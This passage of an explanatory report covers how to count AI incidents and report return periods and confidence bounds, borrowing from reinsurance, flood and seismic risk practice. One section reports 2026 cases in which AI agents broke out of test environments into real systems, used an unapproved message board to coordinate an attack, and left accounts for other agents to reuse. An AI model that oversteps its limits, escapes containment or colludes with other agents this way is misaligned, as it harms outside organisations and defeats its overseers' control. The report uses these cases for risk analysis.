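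Some published figures make clustering look more important than this. *The distribution of aggregate storm risk in a changing climate* (2022) cites an estimate that variation in the number of storms accounts for 50 to 80 percent of the variance in total losses. Some of that variation would exist without clustering, because the number of independent storms also varies from year to year. According to RMS's *One Year Since Dudley, Eunice, and Franklin* (2023), the storms Lothar and Martin have a return period of about 1,000 years if they are independent and 200 to 300 years if storms cluster. These figures presumably refer to their combined loss. In the model that Khare and colleagues used, clustering cannot make any single large loss more frequent.

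### What a contract counts as one event

Insurers buy *reinsurance*, which is insurance for their own losses, and many of these contracts pay per event. Suppose a reinsurer covers the part of each event's loss between 15 and 30 million dollars. The amount it owes for two AI incidents depends on whether they count as one event or two.

| Loss in each of the two incidents | Reinsurer pays if they are two events | Reinsurer pays if they are one event |
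|---|---|---|
| 12 million | nothing | 9 million |
| 40 million | 30 million | 15 million |

Which side gains from a broad definition depends on the size of the losses. The insurer wants to combine small losses to exceed the deductible, but to keep large ones separate so it can collect twice. *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* describes how contracts deal with this through aggregation clauses, which add up losses from the same event, occurrence, catastrophe, cause or accident.

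The number of events a contract covers also determines how clustering affects its price. Khare and colleagues compared two extremes. If the contract covers any number of storms in a year, clustering leaves the reinsurer's average payment unchanged but makes the payments more variable. If the yearly limit is only large enough for one full-sized loss, clustering lowers the average payment, because more of the storms arrive after the cover has run out and the insurer has to pay for them itself.

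The law firm DAC Beachcroft says a typical clause has two parts. The first is what must connect the losses, usually an "event" or a "catastrophe" and less often "one originating cause". The second is a time limit, commonly 72, 96 or 168 hours and sometimes as long as 21 days. The insurer usually chooses when the period starts. When Zuba and Simic merged storms in AIR's model that arrived within three days of each other and caused losses in similar areas, the modelled losses per event rose by 4 to 12 percent. Newer contracts often treat separate storms as separate events even if they arrive within 72 hours.

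Courts have had to decide how much an "event" can include. Mondaq's *Aggregation in reinsurance* quotes the English judge Lord Mustill, who described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way". He wrote that a cause is much less restricted and can be a continuing state of affairs or something that failed to happen.

The insurer Covéa had a reinsurance contract with UnipolSai that covered losses from "one catastrophe" within 168 hours. UnipolSai argued that the spread of Covid-19 was not a catastrophe. HFW's *Reinsurance, catastrophes and hours clauses* reports that the first judge didn't require a catastrophe to be sudden or violent, or to pass Mustill's test of time, place and manner. Stewarts' *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract* reports that the appeal court upheld the award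 in Covéa's favour.

AI incidents will probably raise the same problem. A wrong setting left in place for three months fits Mustill's description of a cause, but it is hardly an event. If it leads to ten losses a week apart, a clause based on "one originating cause" with no time limit would combine all ten, while a 72-hour limit would keep them separate. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies specify what connects losses into one event. This would reduce disputes, but somebody would still have to find out what caused each loss.

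### Counting the incidents of 2026

Several AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had gone beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests and reached real computer systems. The number of incidents depends greatly on what one counts.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations, and four of those runs affected the same organisation. All six took place in tests by the contractor Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

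Three more developers had the same problem. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests, again because of a misconfigured environment. Meta disclosed its own case a day later, which Irregular said was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems. Irregular then said that the breaches by all four developers' models were part of one issue (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*).

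The shared contractor and misconfiguration are well established for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published their own accounts. For Meta and Google, the evidence comes more from brief statements and from Irregular. The accounts also differ on dates, with Constantin placing the incidents in May and Anthropic placing its earliest in April. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether other clients were affected. A count of the cluster that day would have included three developers instead of four.

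The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had a different cause. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the platform. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, about 1,200 agents in separate environments used a shared message board that nobody had approved. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 agents took part in the attack and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

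An analyst who treated those agents as 1,200 independent trials would estimate a 58 percent chance that an agent joins such an attack, with an error of about three percentage points. That error is too small because the agents had the same developer and influenced each other through the board, so the result is closer to one observation than to 1,200. Still, roughly 500 agents didn't take part, so neither the shared developer nor the messages made joining inevitable.

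The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a third group of cases in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity task by seven models in late July. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total aimed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards. It found no evidence that the actions had caused real harm.

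Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test, apparently in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. If the runs were independent, ten runs with such actions out of 122 would give an exact confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent for the chance of unsanctioned action in a run. But AISI wrote that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", and that most came from a single line of activity. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI says its model reused access that another developer's agent had left in public. The actions therefore shared a setup, and some triggered others, even between models from competing companies.

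| | Breaches or unsanctioned actions | Runs or agents | Developers | Immediate causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | up to 8 breaches | 6 runs at Anthropic, others not published | 4 | 1 |
| Hugging Face | 1 breach | about 700 agents | 1 | 1 |
| AISI's test | 19 actions | 10 runs | 2 | 1 |
| Together | up to 28 | more than 700 | 4 | 3 |

Eight is an upper limit on the number of breaches because different developers' models may have reached the same organisation. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both describe a fictional target that happened to share its name with a real website, but neither identifies the site.

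The apparent precision depends on what counts as one event. The upper limit of the exact interval would be 2.2 times the lower limit for 28 independent events, 14 times for three, and 220 times for one. Three seems the most defensible count, since each group had its own immediate cause. But two of the groups involved Mythos 5, and all three occurred while developers or their partners were testing very capable models with reduced safeguards. Someone who regards inadequate containment of such tests as the real cause could reasonably count one event.

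None of these numbers gives the incident rate for ordinary use, where the safeguards are on. Dividing Anthropic's six runs by 141,006 gives one in 23,500, but that isn't the rate for misconfigured tests either. Calculating that rate would require the number of runs in which a model had internet access by mistake and was told it had none, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Disclosure dates could also make it look as though incidents triggered one another when they did not. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's review, and within two weeks of that announcement Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed or were about to disclose further cases. A Hawkes process fitted to the announcement dates would probably imply that one incident raises the rate of others. Although the announcements triggered one another, the breaches at Irregular had a shared cause, and the earliest of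 Anthropic's breaches happened in April, months before the Hugging Face attack.

### Many firms, few providers

Trout and colleagues estimate that three model providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. If so, a fault in one provider's model could cause incidents at many firms at once. Suppose 100 firms use one provider's model and 10 percent of each firm's incidents come from faults that affect all of the provider's clients. Under the beta-factor formula, the variance in the number of incidents is then 10.9 times the mean. If the firms are instead divided evenly among four unrelated providers, the ratio falls to 3.4, while the average number of incidents stays the same.

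This benefit disappears if all the providers' models fail in the same way, and there is some evidence that they often do. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer about 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These results come from test questions, so they don't show how often two agents would make the same costly mistake at work.

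Even a small overlap weakens a backup considerably, as it did for the two aircraft systems that one fire could disable. Suppose a firm uses one model to make payments and another to check them, and each misses one in 1,000 dangerous payments. If a tenth of the errors are shared, both models miss about one in 10,000 dangerous payments, instead of the one in a million expected if their errors were independent. The 60 percent figure can't be used for the shared portion because it describes only questions that both models got wrong. The firm would need to know how often the second model fails when the first does.

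The incidents at Irregular also show that a list of model providers may not reveal the most important connection. The four developers shared a weakness in a contractor's test environment, but an insurer that had covered all of them might have thought its risk was well spread.

Losses can also spread after an incident. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a catastrophe with about 100 billion dollars in direct damage could set off a slowdown that costs several trillion in lost economic output. Insurers could make the slowdown worse by suddenly withdrawing cover, as they did for terrorism after 11 September 2001, when construction projects stalled and airlines grounded aircraft.

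Several things make simultaneous failures less likely or less harmful. Firms give agents different tasks and permissions, so a flaw that causes large losses at a bank may be harmless at a publisher. The beta-factor model leaves out such differences because it assumes that a shared cause always disables everything. At Irregular, the same misconfiguration led to different behaviour in three Claude models. One continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, one persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

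People can also interrupt a chain of events. In AISI's test, a volunteer reviewing an open-source project rejected the most serious attempt to insert harmful code, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alarm. Such fast action lowers η, the number of further events that each event triggers, but does little about a shared cause that has already affected every firm. Concentration can help there, because a provider that finds a fault can repair it for all its clients at once. But a faulty update reaches them just as quickly, so providers have good reason to release changes to a few clients first.

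## How should the bounds on a return period be reported?

Once an analyst has decided what counts as one event, most people expect the result to be reported as a return period. If the invented country's two severe incidents were independent, the simplest estimate is two years. The arithmetic of return periods makes it awkward to add a range to that estimate.

### Turning a rate upside down

With the Jeffreys prior, the two incidents gave the rate a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate parameter 4. Its mean is 0.625 a year, and one divided by 0.625 is 1.6 years. But every possible rate has its own return period, and the mean of those is

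E[1/λ] = 4 / (2.5 − 1) ≈ 2.7 years

The second figure is larger because low rates have very long return periods, which raise the average. The gap becomes extreme if the country has had no incidents in its four years.

| | Two incidents | No incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the mean rate | 1.6 years | 8 years |
| Median return period | 1.8 years | 18 years |
| Mean return period | 2.7 years | infinite |
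| Chance of at least one incident next year | 43% | 11% |

The mean return period is infinite because the rate could be close to zero. Among very low rates, dividing the rate by 100 makes the return period 100 times longer, but the probability of a rate that low or lower falls only by a factor of 10. An analyst who reported this mean would seem to be saying that the country is perfectly safe, even though the same distribution gives an 11 percent chance of an incident next year.

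Averaging the return periods of rival models causes the same problem. In the mild, middle and bad worlds, billion-dollar incidents had return periods of 1,000, 100 and about 36 years. With weights of 50, 25 and 25 percent, the average return period is 534 years, but the average rate is 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years. An insurer that based its price on the 534-year figure would collect premiums worth less than a fifth of its expected claims.

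The range is also lopsided. The exact 95 percent interval for two incidents was 0.55 to 16.5 years, so the upper limit is ten times as far from the estimate of two years as the lower limit is. Reporting "two years, give or take" would be badly misleading. The limits also swap when a rate is converted to a return period, because the highest plausible rate gives the shortest plausible return period. Readers therefore need to know whether an "upper bound" applies to the rate or to the return period.

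Inverting some kinds of interval for the rate does not give the same kind of interval for the return period. The shortest interval that holds 95 percent of the probability for the rate is 0.04 to 1.4 a year, which inverts to 0.7 to 27 years, but the shortest such interval for the return period is 0.4 to 7 years. An interval that leaves 2.5 percent of the probability on each side avoids this problem, because inverting its endpoints gives the matching interval for the return period.

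Even the predictive probabilities don't correspond to a single return period. If the rate were known, a 43 percent chance of an incident next year would imply a return period of 1.8 years. The same gamma distribution gives a 4.4 percent chance of ten years without an incident, which would imply a return period of 3.2 years.

An analyst can safely report the incident count and the exposure it covers, the median return period with an equal-tailed interval, and the chance of an incident over a stated period. The mean return period is best left out.

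For an exceedance curve, the analyst also has to say whether the range is for the loss at a fixed return period or the return period at a fixed loss, because a modest range for one can correspond to an enormous range for the other. Miller's interval of 0.5 to 2.5 times the modelled hurricane loss applies to the loss at a fixed return period. If losses follow a power law with exponent a, multiplying the loss by f divides the frequency of exceeding it by f^a. With the invented country's exponent of 0.6, a factor of 2.5 in the loss changes the return period by a factor of only 1.7. With an exponential tail, the frequency falls much faster. If one event in 1,000 exceeds a given loss, measured from the threshold, one in a million exceeds twice that loss.

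A range can also cover one point on the curve or the whole curve at once. Rougier used whole-curve bands for his flood curves. With 1,500 simulated storms, such a band extends about 3.5 percentage points above and below the curve at every depth. An interval for a single depth that floods exceed with a probability of 1 percent extends only about half a percentage point each way.

### The expected-probability dispute

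Hydrologists have argued since 1960 about what to do when they need one number. Suppose yearly floods follow an exponential distribution and a town has ten years of records. The best-fitting 100-year flood is ln 100, or 4.6, times the average of the ten yearly floods. That average may be too low or too high, and a wall that is too low adds more risk than an equally large error in the other direction removes. If many towns built walls this way from n years of data, the average yearly chance of a flood over the top would be

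(1 + ln(100)/n)^(−n)

which is 2.3 percent for ten years, more than twice the intended 1 percent.

In 1960 the engineer Leo Beard proposed a correction that hydrologists call *expected probability*, which raises the level until the average chance of exceeding it equals the stated chance. Beard worked with the normal distribution. For an exponential distribution, the corrected level is 5.8 times the average flood, which makes the wall 27 percent higher. In *Design events with specified flood risk*, Stedinger (1983) called the uncorrected estimate of the 99th percentile the "traditional choice" for the 100-year design flood.

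The main objection is that the corrected level is on average 27 percent higher than the true 100-year flood. The correction also overstates the risk of a flood over an existing wall. If the true chance of such a flood is 1 percent a year, the best-fitting curve from ten years of data gives 1.5 percent on average, and the corrected one gives 2.7 percent. A government that added up the corrected figures for many towns with such walls would expect nearly three times the real number of floods. *Expected Probability and Annual Damage Estimators* examines the effect on damage estimates and argues that fuller risk analyses better represent a community's vulnerability and the large uncertainty in its expected damages.

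Both sides seem right, but about different questions. Beard's correction suits an engineer who chooses a height from the data and wants the promised protection, but it gives a biased estimate of the risk at a height chosen beforehand. An insurer deciding how much capital would cover a 1-in-200 year is like the engineer. Someone estimating the rate of AI incidents above a fixed threshold of 10 million dollars is like the town with an existing wall.

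The 1982 US federal guidelines left the correction optional and instructed analysts to state whether they had made it. The current edition, *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), calls for federal agencies to use its procedures in all their water planning so that their estimates are uniform. Without uniform procedures, two towns with identical records could publish estimates of the 100-year flood that differ by a quarter.

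### Priors that make predictions come true as often as they should

The size of the shortfall depends on the distribution. Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) measured it in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors* by simulating 5,000 records of 50 yearly values from each of 12 distributions. They fitted a curve to each record, read off a level such as the "200-year" level, and calculated how often new values would exceed it.

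| Stated return period | Actual, normal distribution | Actual, generalised extreme value distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 years | 36 years |
| 100 years | 74 years | 59 years |
| 150 years | 106 years | 76 years |
| 200 years | 135 years | 89 years |

They illustrate the consequence with a government that manages 1,000 independent flood defences, each designed to have a 1 percent chance of failing each year. The government would plan for ten failures a year, but if it had used best-fitting extreme value curves, it should expect about 17.

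The remedy is to average over the unknown parameters with a prior chosen so that stated and actual frequencies agree, which Jewson and his co-authors call a *calibrating prior*. If shifting and stretching can turn any member of a family of distributions into any other, as with normal distributions, a *right Haar prior* makes the two frequencies exactly equal whatever the true parameters are. This works for ten of the 12 distributions, in some cases after a change of variable. It fails for the generalised extreme value distribution and for a version of the generalised Pareto, because shifting and stretching don't change the shape parameter ξ.

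For those two, the researchers chose priors by trial and error. A flat prior on ξ did best, and worked very well with 100 years of data but less well with 25. The Jeffreys prior did worse than the ordinary best-fitting curve on the extreme value distribution. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015), a study of ocean storms, also found that the Jeffreys prior made predictions of large values too low. Choosing a prior is much easier when only one parameter is unknown. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, cite a proof that if any prior matches the frequencies at every level in that case, to a first approximation, it is the Jeffreys prior. For harder cases they propose priors that minimise the total mismatch, often by letting the prior depend on the data. Their theory is an approximation for long records, so it offers little assurance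 about eight incidents.

The losses in the invented country do have an exact solution if they follow a power law above 1 million dollars. *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) also uses the Jeffreys prior for such tails. Let s be the sum of ln(loss / 1 million) over the n recorded incidents. The predictive chance that the next loss exceeds x million is then

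(1 + ln(x)/s)^(−n)

With eight incidents and an estimated exponent of 0.6, s is 13.3, and the chance that an incident costs over a billion dollars is 3.5 percent, compared with 1.6 percent under the best-fitting power law. At two incidents a year, the return period is 14 years instead of 32, although the data are the same.

The choice also affects estimates from real records. Jewson and colleagues used 122 years of temperatures at De Bilt in the Netherlands to estimate how often the 2018 heatwave would recur in the climate of 2022. A best-fitting extreme value curve gave a return period of 90 years, and their three preferred models with calibrating priors gave 34, 44 and 52 years.

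The De Bilt data also show why reporting both a predictive probability and an interval can confuse readers. For return periods beyond about 1,500 years, the predictive probabilities fell outside the 90 percent confidence interval around the best-fitting curve. The two can both be correct, because the predictive probability is an average that includes the extreme possibilities the interval leaves out, and for very rare events those possibilities can account for most of the average.

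However, no general-purpose prior can make up for a record that is far too short for the question. Suppose many countries have the same true rate of severe incidents, and an analyst uses four years of data and the Jeffreys prior to predict each country's chance of a severe incident next year.

| True rate a year | Average predicted chance | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 9.5% |
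| 0.01 | 11% | 1.0% |

At a rate of 0.5 incidents a year, the predictions are almost exactly right. At 0.01 a year they are 11 times too high, because nearly every record is empty and the prior largely determines the prediction. When the record is empty, an analyst should report the upper bound on the rate and say that the data give no lower bound, because a predictive probability would look like a finding even though it is mostly an assumption.

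### Mean or percentile

When the uncertainty comes from rival models, the mean can depend on a model that hardly anybody believes. Suppose a logic tree for billion-dollar AI incidents has three branches. The return period is 2,000 years in the optimistic branch, which has a weight of 40 percent, and ten years in the pessimistic branch. It is 500 years in the middle branch, which has the remaining weight.

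| Weight of the pessimistic branch | Return period from the mean rate | Median | 84th percentile of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420 years | 500 years | 500 years |
| 5% | 159 years | 500 years | 500 years |
| 10% | 89 years | 500 years | 500 years |
| 17% | 55 years | 500 years | 10 years |

With a weight of 5 percent, the pessimistic branch accounts for 79 percent of the mean rate. Few experts could say whether a model they find implausible deserves a weight of 1 percent or 5 percent, but that choice changes the mean rate by a factor of 2.6.

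Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer raised this objection to the use of mean earthquake hazard in 2005, and suggested that engineers choose a percentile instead. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean in a reply, and Roger Musson also argued against percentiles. The argument for the mean is that, as in any single bet, only the average probability matters. The table also shows a weakness of percentiles. A branch that would make the disaster 50 times as frequent has no effect on the 84th percentile at weights between 1 and 10 percent, but at 17 percent the percentile jumps to that branch's value.

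Engineers design critical infrastructure with different seismic hazard curves, such as the mean or the 84th percentile, according to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026). The paper compares 30 assessments, nearly all for nuclear sites. In most of them, the mean level of shaking was about 1.2 times the median. Given the steepness of the hazard curves, this implies a mean frequency roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times the median. In a few assessments, the ratio for shaking was two or three times as high.

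The mean curve tends to lie close to the median at short return periods, but the gap often grows for rarer events, and at long return periods the mean can reach the 84th percentile. The three worlds of the invented country follow this pattern, since the bad world accounts for 38 percent of the average rate of million-dollar incidents and 70 percent of the average rate of billion-dollar ones.

The mean hazard can depend heavily on how much uncertainty the analysts allow for. Around 1990, two American teams assessed the hazard at the same nuclear sites. Their median curves were broadly similar, but one team allowed for much more uncertainty, and its mean hazard was significantly higher. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, warned that failing to capture epistemic uncertainty can also bias the mean.

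The mean seems the better basis for a decision, as long as the report also gives the median and the share of the mean from the most pessimistic branch. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas consider the mean-to-median ratio a poor measure of total uncertainty because a few outlying branches can dominate it. That sensitivity makes the ratio useful to someone who is about to rely on the mean.

### What readers make of it

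Even a correct return period is easy to misunderstand. A homeowner who has just had a "100-year" flood may conclude that the next 99 years are safe, though the chance of another next year is still 1 percent. In *Dismissing return periods!* (2015), Francesco Serinaldi argued that the concept causes too many misinterpretations. He recommended that analysts instead report the risk over a structure's design life, as Rootzén and Katz also do.

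Showing a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly, less than officials sometimes fear, in five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and her colleagues reported in 2020. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants, and one ran on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without an indication of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty when it was included. A verbal statement that the number might be somewhat higher or lower reduced their trust more than a range did.

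The experiments are good evidence for printing a range in numbers. The evidence is weaker for estimates of AI incident rates, because the experiments used facts about the present with fairly narrow ranges. Readers may react differently to a future rate whose upper limit is 30 times its lower one.

Readers also need to know whether a range describes the rate of incidents or the number that occur in a given year. In the invented country, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.6 a year. The number of incidents next year will be a whole number, and there is a 96 percent chance that it will be two or fewer.

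Researchers who evaluate AI systems often give no range at all. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed tests of fairness in hiring tools and found that 75 percent of the results came without any estimate of variability. They recommend giving probabilities together with a judgement of how strong the underlying knowledge is, and propose a standard report card for this, which they haven't yet tested on readers. A separate judgement would help here because "43 percent" looks the same whether it comes from two incidents or 200, but it depends much on the prior only when it comes from two.

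### Which bound should a regulator use?

Suppose the law in the invented country allows at most one severe incident a year. The exact interval for the rate runs from 0.06 to 1.8 incidents a year. The agents pass if the regulator uses the lower bound or the mean of 0.625, and fail if it uses the upper bound. Under the gamma distribution, the probability that the true rate exceeds the legal limit is 16 percent.

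The EU's AI Act leaves this kind of choice open. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no official method for calculating it. A regulator could use an upper confidence bound on the risk to be cautious, or a lower one to avoid unnecessary rules. The choice matters because companies do much of the assessment themselves. Under Article 6(3), for example, a provider can decide that a system in a listed sensitive area poses no significant risk and is therefore not "high-risk".

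Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could engage in "risk hacking" by choosing whichever interpretation suits them. A company that treats an unobserved event as having a probability of zero would have a reason to collect as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues attribute this treatment to frequentists, which is a little unfair, since the rule of three is a frequentist method and never gives an upper bound of zero. But a company could still report the estimate of zero without the upper bound.

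The definition of the event can also change how large the risk looks. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation in a billion and holds three billion conversations a year. The risk per conversation looks negligible, but the chance of at least one such harm in the year is 95 percent.

An upper bound improves the incentives. A firm with no incidents would report the following after 1 million and 10 million hours of agent work.

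| Figure the regulator asks for | After 1 million hours | After 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest estimate, or lower bound | 0 | 0 |
| Mean with the Jeffreys prior, per million hours | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 95% upper bound, per million hours | 3 | 0.3 |

If the regulator uses the figure in the first row, the firm gains nothing from a longer record, and its figure may rise above zero. With either of the other rows, ten times as much safe work cuts the figure to a tenth. The regulator can therefore reward longer records with either an upper bound or a mean, as long as it sets the prior for the mean itself.

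Upper bounds also have drawbacks. They penalize small companies, which have few hours of data, and they can't be added together. If 100 firms each record 1 million hours without an incident, their upper bounds add up to 300 incidents per 100 million hours. But if their agents are equally safe, pooling the data gives an upper bound of three incidents per 100 million hours. A government deciding how much emergency capacity to pay for should therefore start from the mean and the full distribution around it.

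When one company asks for permission and controls how much evidence exists, it seems best to use an upper bound as a burden of proof. The mean seems best for weighing total costs against benefits. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act considers severity first and probability second, which would fit a rule that demands the upper bound only for the gravest harms. They also suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, which makes risk hacking harder because a company can't hide the unfavourable estimates. The regulator would still have to fix the confidence level and the definition of an event in advance.

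### A model statement

For the invented country, with its steady 5 million hours a year, a complete statement could read as follows.

> In four years and 20 million hours of work, AI agents in this country caused two severe incidents, defined as single events that do actual harm and cost at least 10 million dollars. The simplest estimate is 0.5 incidents a year, or one per 10 million hours. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is 0.06 to 1.8 a year, or a return period of between seven months and 16.5 years. If the agents work 5 million hours next year and stay equally safe per hour, the chance of at least one severe incident is 43 percent, and the chance of three or more is 4 percent. If they work 10 million hours, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. These predictions use a Jeffreys prior. Other common priors give 36 to 49 percent instead of 43. All these figures assume that the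 two incidents had separate causes and that the record is complete. If the incidents shared a cause, the interval is 0.006 to 1.4 clusters a year, and each cluster may contain several incidents. If half of all severe incidents went unreported, the estimated rates double. The figures don't cover later generations of agents or kinds of failure that nobody has seen, and they provide almost no information about billion-dollar losses.

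The last sentence is included because a four-year record has only a 4 percent chance of containing a once-in-100-years incident. *On the reliability of estimated return periods for climate extremes* uses the same kind of calculation to relate a dataset's size to the rarity of the events it can be expected to contain.

The formula can give the chance of another severe incident in the next ten years, but the statement leaves it out because firms will probably have replaced the agents several times by then. The statement gives the return period only as a range. Most newspapers would print just one line of it, and the line that keeps the most information is "two severe incidents in four years, and a 43 percent chance of another next year if the agents and their workload stay the same".
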